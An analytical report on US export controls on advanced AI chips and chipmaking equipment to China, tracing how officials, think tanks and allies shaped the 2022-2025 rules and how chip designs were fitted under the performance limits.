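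Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way, but she had also picked Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon logistics chief, to run BIS. Three weeks after the rule came out, Estevez said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that nobody had ever told him to balance security against trade, and that Raimondo's guidance was to protect national security. His account is hard to reconcile with the interagency fight that others remember, unless most of that fight took place above him or before he arrived.

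NSC officials replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American chips and software, so the US could not count on China staying dependent. Meanwhile, American chips would help China's military and state hackers develop AI faster. Chhabra made a historical version of this argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a 2025 interview. In one industry after another, he said, China had bought foreign technology until it could make its own, then pushed out the foreign supplier. He added that US action against the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei had already taught Beijing not to rely on American technology. (Chhabra was by then head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that supports the controls.)

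The Treasury predicted that China would make its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that chokepoint research from CSET and NSCAI bore directly on this prediction, because it had found that China could not easily build the necessary equipment. This finding counters the prediction only if governments restrict the equipment as well.

However, the Treasury was closer than the NSC to CSET's published position on sales of finished chips. Neither Khan and Flynn in 2020 nor Khan in 2021 had recommended denying the best AI chips to every buyer in China.

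Chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan, and one NSC official called the effort by firms such as Nvidia a "scorched-earth campaign." The Carnegie Endowment reports that toolmakers were generally more supportive than chipmakers because they had less exposure to the Chinese market. But The Wire China reports that the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a prominent lobbyist's firm and sent large numbers of letters to Congress and federal agencies about losing ground to foreign rivals. Timing may explain some of the difference, because The Wire China describes how the companies responded once the rule's text was available.

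Biden sided with the NSC. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the argument still slowed the final decision, made the rollout more cautious and led officials to plan on updating the controls gradually, about once a year.

### Why October 2022?

In early 2022, Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. US officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it and while China's own chip production was still limited, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly. By spring, senior officials were telling American executives about the planned controls. The NZ Herald reported that the officials were responding to intelligence that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to break US encryption.

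On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Over the next week or so, China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defense zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One former official told the Carnegie Endowment that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. Another told The Wire China that it made steps already well under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to it.

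On August 26, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, and any system containing such chips. About $400 million of Nvidia's sales that quarter were at risk, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. The government cited the risk of military use or diversion to the military. AMD faced similar restrictions.

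These letters puzzled many people when the companies disclosed them around September 1. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* treated them as an early, partial view of the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in full on October 7 as an interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The equipment restrictions took effect that day, and the restrictions on Americans helping advanced Chinese factories followed five days later.

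When the moderator at CNAS asked Estevez why BIS had not waited for the allies, he replied that the rule was ready and that "the timing just worked out, frankly." An official speaking on the record in October 2022 had good reason not to connect the rule with Taiwan, so the later interviews are probably more reliable on this point. The Taiwan crisis may have determined when the government acted, but it cannot explain why officials had a plan, because it came months after Biden's approval.

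### What officials took from the advice

The table compares the October 2022 rule with Khan's January 2021 brief, except in the last row, which compares it with NSCAI's final report.

| Subject | Published advice | What officials did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Presumption of denial, with cutoffs at 28 or 16 nm likely to last longest | Presumption of denial for factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, with separate limits for memory | Close |
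| Foreign-owned factories in China | Consider exempting existing ones, on conditions | Case-by-case review | Close |
| Parts for building the machines | Control key inputs to EUV machines, such as light sources and mirrors | Restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers more generally | Same idea, but broader |
| Repairs and technical help | Control technical data, so that foreign firms cannot service the machines | Require licenses for help from US citizens and companies | Same aim, different method |
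| AI chips | Have sellers report their customers, then restrict dangerous users and uses if necessary | Require a license for any buyer in China, above a performance limit | Conflict |
| Chips made abroad | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly, if allies will not cooperate | Apply it to advanced chips for all of China | Same tool, used more widely |
| Allied participation | Act jointly, and avoid acting alone where other suppliers exist | Act before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed | Partial conflict |
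| Large cloud purchases | Vet customers and possibly require licenses | No equivalent control | Not adopted |
| Size of the US lead | Two generations | As large as possible | More ambitious |

The most informative match is that BIS, like Khan, distinguished Chinese-owned factories from those of US and allied companies. Those companies would have asked for the same exception, though, so its inclusion does not prove that officials took it from CSET.

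CSET took the idea of using the foreign direct product rule from the government, which had already used it against Huawei, so the rule's presence in both CSET's proposals and the October 2022 controls is weaker evidence of CSET's influence. Khan cited TSMC's compliance as evidence that the rule worked. McGuire likewise told The Wire China that researchers found the chokepoint and the Trump administration showed that the US had the legal tools to use it.

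The controls were consistent with the advice about acting alone for some products but not others. Estevez said the rule added about 11 types of tool to the control list and that only US firms made them. Controlling those tools fit Khan's advice, at least until a Dutch or Japanese firm developed its own version. But BIS also required licenses for other American goods going to advanced Chinese factories, including machines with foreign competitors. With those machines, the US took the risk Khan had described, that Chinese buyers would switch suppliers.

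Khan had described US controls on American technology as putting "skin in the game," and Estevez used the same phrase to explain why BIS went first. This is weak evidence that the brief influenced him, because the phrase is common and Estevez said that allies kept asking for American skin in the game.

At Brookings' *Global China* event on September 30, 2022, a week before the rule, Chhabra explained how officials chose which technologies to control. Officials looked for technologies that China would find slow and difficult to copy, and avoided controls that would merely shift an American firm's sales to a foreign competitor. He called chipmaking equipment central and said that cooperation with other countries was crucial. The approach he described as government policy is close to CSET's test for a chokepoint.

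### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan announced the change in the government's aims on September 16, 2022, at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after NSCAI closed. CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* lists the four parts of the strategy Sullivan set out: investing in science and technology, attracting and training skilled people, protecting US technological advantages, and deepening alliances. On the third, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

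NSCAI had recommended a two-generation lead only 18 months earlier. McGuire, who had directed the commission's research, was now on the NSC team working on the controls, so officials knew about the recommendation when they dropped it.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, a technical reason for the change was that officials thought large numbers of older chips would soon match the computing power of advanced ones for training AI models. With transistor density doubling each generation, a buyer two generations behind would need very roughly four times as much silicon for the same work and would pay much more for electricity. Officials assumed that China would find ways around the cost and energy limits, in which case a two-generation gap would delay it less than NSCAI had hoped.

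Chhabra gave a political reason, telling ChinaTalk that during the Cold War, Western governments had not tried to give the Soviet Union technology that was two generations old. That approach became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the US had no major rival preparing to fight it. If China was now such a rival, he argued, the US had to reconsider the approach.

The new aim affected how BIS designed the chip limits. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez whether the limit would rise as chips improved, Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was. Under a fixed limit, the gap between what China and US companies can buy grows as new chips get better, whereas a two-generation rule would have let China buy better chips over time while staying two generations behind. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022) described the rules as an attempt to fatally undermine China's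 ability to make chips.

### CSET's study of Chinese military purchases

In June 2022, CSET published *Silicon Twist*, which presented evidence that appeared to support a broad chip control. *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for AI chips, covering 97 individual chips. The American firms Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea had made them. It found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese firms such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

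The existing rules had probably not required a license for any of the 97 chips. The military bought through seven intermediaries, none of which appeared on US lists of restricted users. If BIS listed these suppliers, others could take their place. The military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips like any other civilian customer. CSET concluded that controls on particular users were probably not enough, and suggested controls based on the chips' technical features.

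The October rule, under which a chip's specifications rather than its buyer determine whether it needs a license for China, nearly follows from this reasoning. The reasoning also exposes a weakness in CSET's 2021 advice to "broadly permit" commercial sales while denying chips to the military, which works only if officials can tell the two kinds of customer apart.

But BIS's October rule went further than the researchers had recommended. They wanted allies, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, to support the controls, and warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the US industry. They also wrote that the question of how best to manage the Chinese military's access to chips involved too many unknowns to answer confidently. The rule was not a full embargo, since China could still buy chips below the limit.

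The sample also included only 97 chips, far too few to train a large AI model, and public records leave out secret purchases. The study was good evidence that the Chinese military could get American AI chips through ordinary sellers, but it could not show how many chips the military had or how the military used them.

More importantly, the study came out about six months after the NSC had an initial plan and, by The Wire China's account, after Biden's approval. It might have helped officials defend the policy or settle details, and they could have seen the findings before publication, but neither interview-based account mentions it. After the decision, Nikkei Asia apparently cited the study in its coverage of the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD, according to CSET's *U.S. tightens chip export rules to China, hitting Nvidia and AMD*.

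### How much did the institutes matter?

There is strong evidence that research institutes influenced the equipment controls. CSET published its first major proposal in April 2020, before the transition team began work, and the people who wrote about equipment controls at CSET and NSCAI then worked on them in government. The Carnegie Endowment reports that many of Biden's leading technology advisers developed their thinking at institutes such as CSET. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were the two most influential organizations outside government in thinking through the options. Allen had no obvious reason to flatter a rival institute, but he largely shared the views of the people whose influence he was judging.

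The text of the rule is less conclusive. Several of its features match Khan's brief, but each could plausibly have come from another source, and none is as distinctive as an unusual number copied from a paper would be. BIS also used tools that the brief had not proposed, notably the restriction on help from US citizens.

Further restrictions on equipment were likely even without CSET. The Trump administration had already acted against EUV sales, SMIC and Huawei, and Allen called the weak effect of its first Huawei controls "a humbling experience." By 2021, a new administration had a precedent, a tested legal method and a Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up. Without CSET, though, the restrictions might have come later or covered fewer of the chokepoints, because officials dealing with the Treasury and industry would still have had to work out a plan.

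The published research explains much less about the rule's controls on AI chips. CSET and NSCAI had both recommended allowing most commercial sales to continue. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises in the rule was that US firms would not be selling AI chips to China at all.

Officials' beliefs about AI progress are a better explanation. The NSC team assumed that AI would improve exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. They also had informal contacts at leading AI companies, who could have given them that view as easily as any think tank. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, and Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language models had been "a big focus" of the chip controls, but it was easier to explain the policy by pointing to nuclear modeling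 and weapons design. He said those uses were real but did not need enough chips for export controls to affect them much. Official statements from 2022 therefore do not fully explain why the government restricted the chips.

CSET probably still contributed to the chip rule, because it had brought together people who understood the supply chain and were ready to use it. Their published recommendations did not bind them. Khan warned in 2021 that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the US industry, but he helped design the 2022 controls. In 2025 he told The Wire China that unlimited sales to China of a weakened version of Nvidia's B300 chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy."

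## Setting performance limits for AI chips

The October 2022 controls on AI chips apply to every buyer in China, so BIS had to define which chips were advanced enough to need a license. It set limits on measurements that manufacturers publish for each chip, because a list of product names would have gone out of date whenever Nvidia released a new one. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later BIS changed what it measured.

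### The October 2022 test

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for export to China only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions, and score 4,800 or more for processing speed. The data rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the links between chips are slow, the processors spend time waiting for data.

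The speed score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. AI chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the length gives similar scores for both. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give a score of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

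Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its links run at 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions. The newer H100 does about 989 trillion, which gives it a score of 15,824, and its links run at 900 GB/s.

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. Those speeds would have given the A100 a score of 9,984, but BIS counted only dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing.

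Both limits probably came from the A100. The speed limit is 4 percent below the A100's score, and the link limit equals the A100's link speed. The August letter to Nvidia had used the same benchmark.

### How Nvidia got under the limit

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but slower links, at 400 GB/s. It scored 4,992, above the speed limit, but did not need a license because its links were too slow to meet the other condition. Nvidia made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800. Chinese companies could therefore buy the full processing speed of Nvidia's best chip, which was three times the speed limit.

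The slower links were a small handicap. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability." Allen and Goldston report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, and that R1 was much better than financial analysts had thought possible for a Chinese firm. This is good evidence that the link condition was a mistake, but weaker evidence that developers can manage with slow chips, because the H800's processor was as fast as the H100's.

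CSIS argues that BIS relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. The 2022 rule partly anticipated this by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" links of 600 GB/s, but BIS took the link speed from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Nvidia needed neither workaround, because it could legally sell a chip with slower links.

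### The October 2023 test

BIS released a new test on October 17, 2023, and it took effect a month later. BIS dropped the link condition, renamed the speed score total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes only processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced factories, and excludes memory.

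The law firm Baker McKenzie confirms that BIS removed link speed as a criterion, although BIS told a commenter in the same document that it was keeping the criterion. The text of the new limits contains no link condition.

The table gives the limits for chips that companies design or market for data centers.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
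| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice, or a license if BIS objects |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice, or a license if BIS objects |

A seller using the notice procedure had to tell BIS about the sale and wait up to 25 days while BIS and other agencies reviewed it. Sales to military users did not qualify. Chips for other purposes, such as gaming, were exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and eligible for the notice procedure above it.

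A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 needed a license or notice only if its performance density was also high enough, so CSIS overstates the change when it describes it as a cut in the speed limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together. Suppose Nvidia cut the A100's design in half. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density would still be about 6, so it would need a license. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 1,248 and need neither a license nor notice. BIS may have left chips this small unrestricted because large numbers of them are harder to connect.

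The results for four Nvidia chips are below. The calculations use Nvidia's figures for dense 16-bit operations and the area of the processor die. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, has a die the same size as the H100's.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | License under 2022 test? | License under 2023 test? |
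|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The A800's TPP was high enough to fail the 2023 test, so removing the link condition would have been enough to restrict the chip. It also failed on density, because the 5.92 density limit, like the 4,800 TPP limit, is just below the A100's figure.

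The H20 would have passed the 2022 test despite its fast links, because its speed score was less than half the limit. It also fell just under two of the 2023 limits for the notice procedure, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against the limit of 3.2 for slower chips. If the H20 had been 1.4 percent faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling it to China. The government did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025.

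Neither test measured how fast a chip reads its own memory. The H20 reads data at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the original H100's 3.35, which makes it much more useful for running trained AI models than expected from its TPP. For this reason, CSIS argues that the early controls gave too little weight to memory. BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory as a separate product in December 2024, but that did not affect the memory packaged with an H20.

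The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad. It applied the controls to more countries as well, to make it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips through third countries. BIS published a separate rule on chipmaking equipment the same day.

### The argument over the 2023 limit

Officials argued for months about how fast a chip China should be able to buy, according to four former officials who spoke to The Wire China. One person said the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the three other agencies involved rejected the idea. Raimondo did support other measures to tighten the controls, including applying them to more countries.

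The account of Commerce's proposal comes from a single unnamed source, but it fits the department's caution in the debate before the 2022 rule. The extra limits mattered because, if BIS had kept only the 4,800 limit, Nvidia could have slowed the A800 by about 4 percent and kept selling it without a license or notice. Under the density limits, Nvidia would at least have had to notify BIS of the sale.

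Raimondo sounded much stricter in public. At a defense forum in December 2023, she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit that still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS did not respond that way to the H20.

Nvidia seems to have had little influence on the limit. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have done better by arguing about where the line should be.

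Former officials told The Wire China that the technical limits were the hardest part of the controls to get right. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, called drawing the line "a fraught process" and said that officials had to keep updating the rules because their information kept changing. Henshall (2023) reported in Time's *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* that Raimondo had also expected changes at least once a year.

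Officials may need to tighten a limit when a company finds a way around it, as Nvidia did with the A800. But they may also come under pressure to loosen it as chips improve, since a fixed limit restricts more of the market every year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the speed of the best chips relative to a chip just below a fixed limit would increase tenfold in less than five years.

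BIS made its controls stricter in 2023 but left the main speed limit at 4,800, as Estevez had expected.

### What commenters and institutes proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked in October 2022 whether it should control more chips or define them differently. The docket for the October 2022 rule shows 49 comments, of which BIS counted 43 as responsive. The comments included two that trade groups submitted on January 13, 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) and the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

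BIS sorted the comments into 78 topics and answered each one in the introduction to the 2023 rule. It did not name the commenters, so readers cannot tell from the answers alone which ideas came from companies, institutes or individuals.

Commenters on the chip test mostly asked BIS to clarify the calculation. Some said that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed and based TPP on multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each step counts as two operations. The A100 does 156 trillion steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as before.

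After complaints about a catch-all provision for products in other categories that reached the chip limits, BIS also replaced it with a list of nine categories. But it rejected a request to exempt computers that contained only one restricted chip, because exporters could then avoid the controls by putting each chip in a computer.

None of the 78 topics in BIS's summary of the comments includes a proposal for a density test or a limit on memory bandwidth. One commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate link speed, not to drop it. BIS may have left proposals in individual letters out of its summary, but on this evidence the comments improved the definition of speed and did not produce the main changes to the test.

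The best-documented outside influence on the test is the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a BIS advisory group with members from industry and government. Assistant Secretary Kendler discussed the chip rule with the committee on November 2, 2022, while BIS was still taking comments (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). BIS later said it had worked closely with the committee on the technical note that defines TPP. It also said it had consulted its advisory committees extensively about the new limits, but it did not say what they had recommended or whether they had suggested using density.

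Khan proposed a cutoff that only data center chips would reach, and CSET later called for controls based on technical features. Both proposals are compatible with the tests BIS adopted, but neither is specific enough to explain why BIS chose those tests.

There is no documented link between an institute's proposal and the 600 GB/s limit, the density test or any other numerical threshold. BIS did not name a policy institute when it explained either test. In 2023 it attributed what it had learned to "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community," and the first two could include work by institutes. One commenter cited research that found Chinese military systems mostly used older chips that US controls would hardly affect. BIS replied that the most advanced weapons and supercomputers needed better chips.

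Institutes could still have influenced the limits through their former staff. Khan, for example, could have suggested a measure inside government without anyone publishing it first. But The Wire China does not report who proposed the link condition or the density test.

Industry groups kept asking for clarification after the 2023 rule. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* called for separate categories for chips that needed a license and chips that needed only notice.

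### Combining many weaker chips

A limit on each chip's performance does not limit how much total computing power a country can buy. By TPP, a company that can buy 67,000 H20s has about the same nominal processing power as one with 10,000 H100s. CSIS considers this substitution inefficient but effective. The buyer needs more electricity and networking equipment, and its engineers have to divide the work among more chips. Training on H20s therefore costs more than TPP suggests, although the H20's fast memory partly offsets these disadvantages when companies run finished models.

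The density test makes substitution more expensive. A data center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimeters of silicon to avoid both the license and notice requirements. At the A100's density, the same chip would occupy only about 400. But the test does not restrict how many chips a customer can buy, and it sets no density limit for chips with a TPP under 1,600.

The 2022 controls included a limit on total computing power for supercomputers. An exporter needed a license if it knew that its product would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a combined speed of at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones. The H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so a system with roughly 4,500 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold.

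This limit is harder to enforce than a limit on each chip, because the exporter has to know what the customer will build. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the threshold and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it would keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List and did not expect exporters to get a statement from every computer user in China. It also said computers connected over long distances through the internet would not count as one supercomputer. Regulators later tried other ways to limit total computing power, including thresholds for data centers abroad.

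In August 2025, President Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its B300 chip with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told The Wire China that even a half-speed B300 would outperform the H100 and greatly exceed the 2023 limits. According to Nvidia's figures, the B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 56,000 at 4-bit precision. A half-speed version would therefore have a TPP of about 28,000, nearly six times the main limit and 1.8 times that of the H100.

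Khan objected that Chinese companies could buy enough of the slower chips to make up for the lost speed. Two half-speed B300s would have the same nominal processing power as one full-speed chip, so halving the speed would mainly raise the buyer's costs. But Khan was talking about unlimited sales. If the government allowed the sale of only a few thousand chips, they would add little to China's total processing power, whatever their speed.

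The same reasoning applies to the H200, which BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent policy changes could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first ratio matches the gap between the B300 and the H20, and the second matches the gap between the B300 and the H200. If BIS approves the sales, a Chinese company would need about four H200s to match the nominal speed of one B300, instead of about 24 H20s.

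## Controlling chipmaking equipment and memory with allies

In October 2022, BIS could stop American companies from equipping advanced Chinese chip factories, but it had no agreement with the Netherlands or Japan. Without their help, it could not easily stop sales of advanced lithography machines, which no US company makes. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines that compete with those of Applied Materials and Lam Research, so it can fill orders that the American firms have to refuse.

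For memory, the US needs South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest suppliers of HBM.

### The January 2023 agreement

Less than four months after the US acted alone, the US, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement in Washington. According to Fedasiuk and Torres's study for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, the agreement covered lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. The governments have not published the details, so outsiders have to infer them from the rules each country then issued. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the first Dutch ones in September.

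The Dutch government restricted ASML's machines a few models at a time. In late 2023 it restricted exports to China of the three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The older NXT:1980i can also make 7-nanometer chips, but the US required a license for it only for sales to a few advanced factories. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i had dropped to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 as Chinese factories bought the next best model instead. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

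The Netherlands added the 1980i and the even older 1970i to its licensing rules in September 2024, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The rules required a license for exports but did not ban them, and a year later the committee still described the older immersion machines as available to most Chinese buyers.

Chris McGuire worked on the controls at the NSC before moving to the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2025, he told a House subcommittee how US and allied rules still differed. The table summarizes his testimony, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025).

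| Subject | US rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools restricted for all of China | A list of advanced tools, leaving out some immersion machines | Much the same list, with the same omission |
| Other tools for advanced Chinese factories | All US tools restricted | Only certain advanced tools restricted |
| Servicing at those factories | US citizens and companies need a license, and US firms have stopped | Largely unrestricted |
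| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most major firms through the Entity List | Unrestricted, except parts specially designed for controlled tools |

Servicing may be the most important of these differences. Immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and ASML often does it on site. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep the machines running without ASML. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians could take over and that China would then build its own permanent maintenance industry. Nobody has tested either claim on a large scale. In 2025, the Trump administration asked both allies to stop the maintenance, but that November McGuire reported that allied firms still had staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities.

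### The December 2024 rule

On December 2, 2024, BIS put more pressure on some allies than on others. It added software tools and 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, and extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Malaysia or Israel, where toolmakers also have factories.

McGuire says officials extended the rule after learning that foreign subsidiaries of US and allied toolmakers were supplying Chinese factories that their parent companies could not supply themselves. Companies had discussed this openly. On a 2020 earnings call, KLA's chief executive said a new US rule would affect tools the company made in California, and mentioned that it also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

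CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, measured the shift by comparing the three largest US toolmakers' sales in China with exports of chipmaking equipment from the US to China. The sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, so roughly two thirds of the equipment was shipping from other countries by 2024. The study is useful evidence of the problem, but it probably didn't influence the rule, because CSIS released it only days before.

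It is easier to trace how some of the new companies got onto the Entity List. In October 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee wrote to the Commerce Department that Huawei's secret network of chip factories appeared to include Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS listed all three in December. The letter may have influenced that decision, but the committee also says the government had long been concerned about associates of these companies, so BIS may already have been preparing to list them.

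BIS set a limit on memory's bandwidth density, the speed at which a memory stack transfers data divided by its area. A stack needs a license for export to China if it exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, as all HBM in production at the time did. The foreign direct product rule covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix because they make it with American technology, so BIS did not need a new Korean law. None of the 13 options in Khan's 2021 brief singled out HBM, so CSET's early plan does not explain the control.

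The HBM control will work only as long as China cannot make enough HBM of its own. According to some estimates cited by the House Select Committee, HBM is a key limit on China's production of AI chips. CXMT, China's leading maker of the type of memory chip used in HBM, plans to expand into HBM, and four of the five big toolmakers sell to it. BIS restricts American help for CXMT's advanced production but has not put the company on the Entity List. Korean memory and allied equipment are part of the same problem because CXMT needs the equipment to replace the memory.

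### A teardown and the foundry rule

The foundry rule of January 2025 followed the discovery of a TSMC-made processor die in a Huawei Ascend 910B. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found the die in October 2024. TSMC was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei. It had apparently made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and it stopped shipping to Sophgo. The case exposed a weakness in the performance limits, since a foundry relied partly on its customer to say what a chip was and who would use it.

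BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or better is a restricted AI chip. It can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved or authorized the designer, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, by comparison, has 54 billion. Transistor count is a rough measure of performance, but a packaging company can estimate it without relying on the customer's description of the design.

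The teardown is probably the best example of outside research leading to one of these rules. TechInsights published no policy proposal, but it produced a specific fact, and within three months BIS issued a rule aimed at that failure. It is less certain whether the rule is being enforced. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called for the government to enforce a Biden-era rule, apparently this one, on chipmakers' checks of their customers.

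### Do controls help China's toolmakers?

CSIS published two studies in late 2024 that reached nearly opposite conclusions about equipment controls. In "The Double-Edged Sword," Reinsch argues that broad US controls have pushed China away from American tools by making American suppliers look unreliable. He recommends limiting further unilateral controls and giving allies incentives to join common ones.

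Allen cites a 2015 Chinese government roadmap to argue that China had already decided to replace foreign tools. The roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer production by 2020, build an immersion lithography machine by 2025 and build an EUV machine by 2030. US restrictions on ZTE came later, in 2018. Allen accepts that the restrictions made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more, but doubts that the restrictions made Chinese firms better at building such tools.

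Allen's best example is the memory maker YMTC, which began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US control applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. Allen concludes that fear of future controls was enough to prompt the effort, so relaxing the current ones would not change Chinese behavior. But YMTC's fear came from what the US had done to other Chinese companies, which is close to Reinsch's claim.

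The table compares the two CSIS studies with McGuire's testimony and the AEI paper.

| Source | Data and method | Main finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsch | Reviews the tools Chinese buyers are replacing, the growth of Chinese toolmakers and sales by firms in third countries | Unilateral controls push buyers away from US suppliers | Beijing's own plans would have had some of the same effects. Toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for the work |
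| CSIS (Allen) | Chinese policy documents, trade data, the revenue of six large toolmakers and research spending by eight Chinese ones | China's effort began before the controls, and US sales kept growing | Stockpiling raised sales, and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries publish no accounts. RAND paid for the work |
| McGuire | Comparison of national rules, Congress's sales data and companies' chip plans | Controls slow China, but allied gaps weaken them | He helped make the policy he is judging |
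| Fedasiuk and Torres | Estimate of what China's lithography machines can produce | China can make large numbers of advanced chips with older machines | The estimate is a theoretical maximum |

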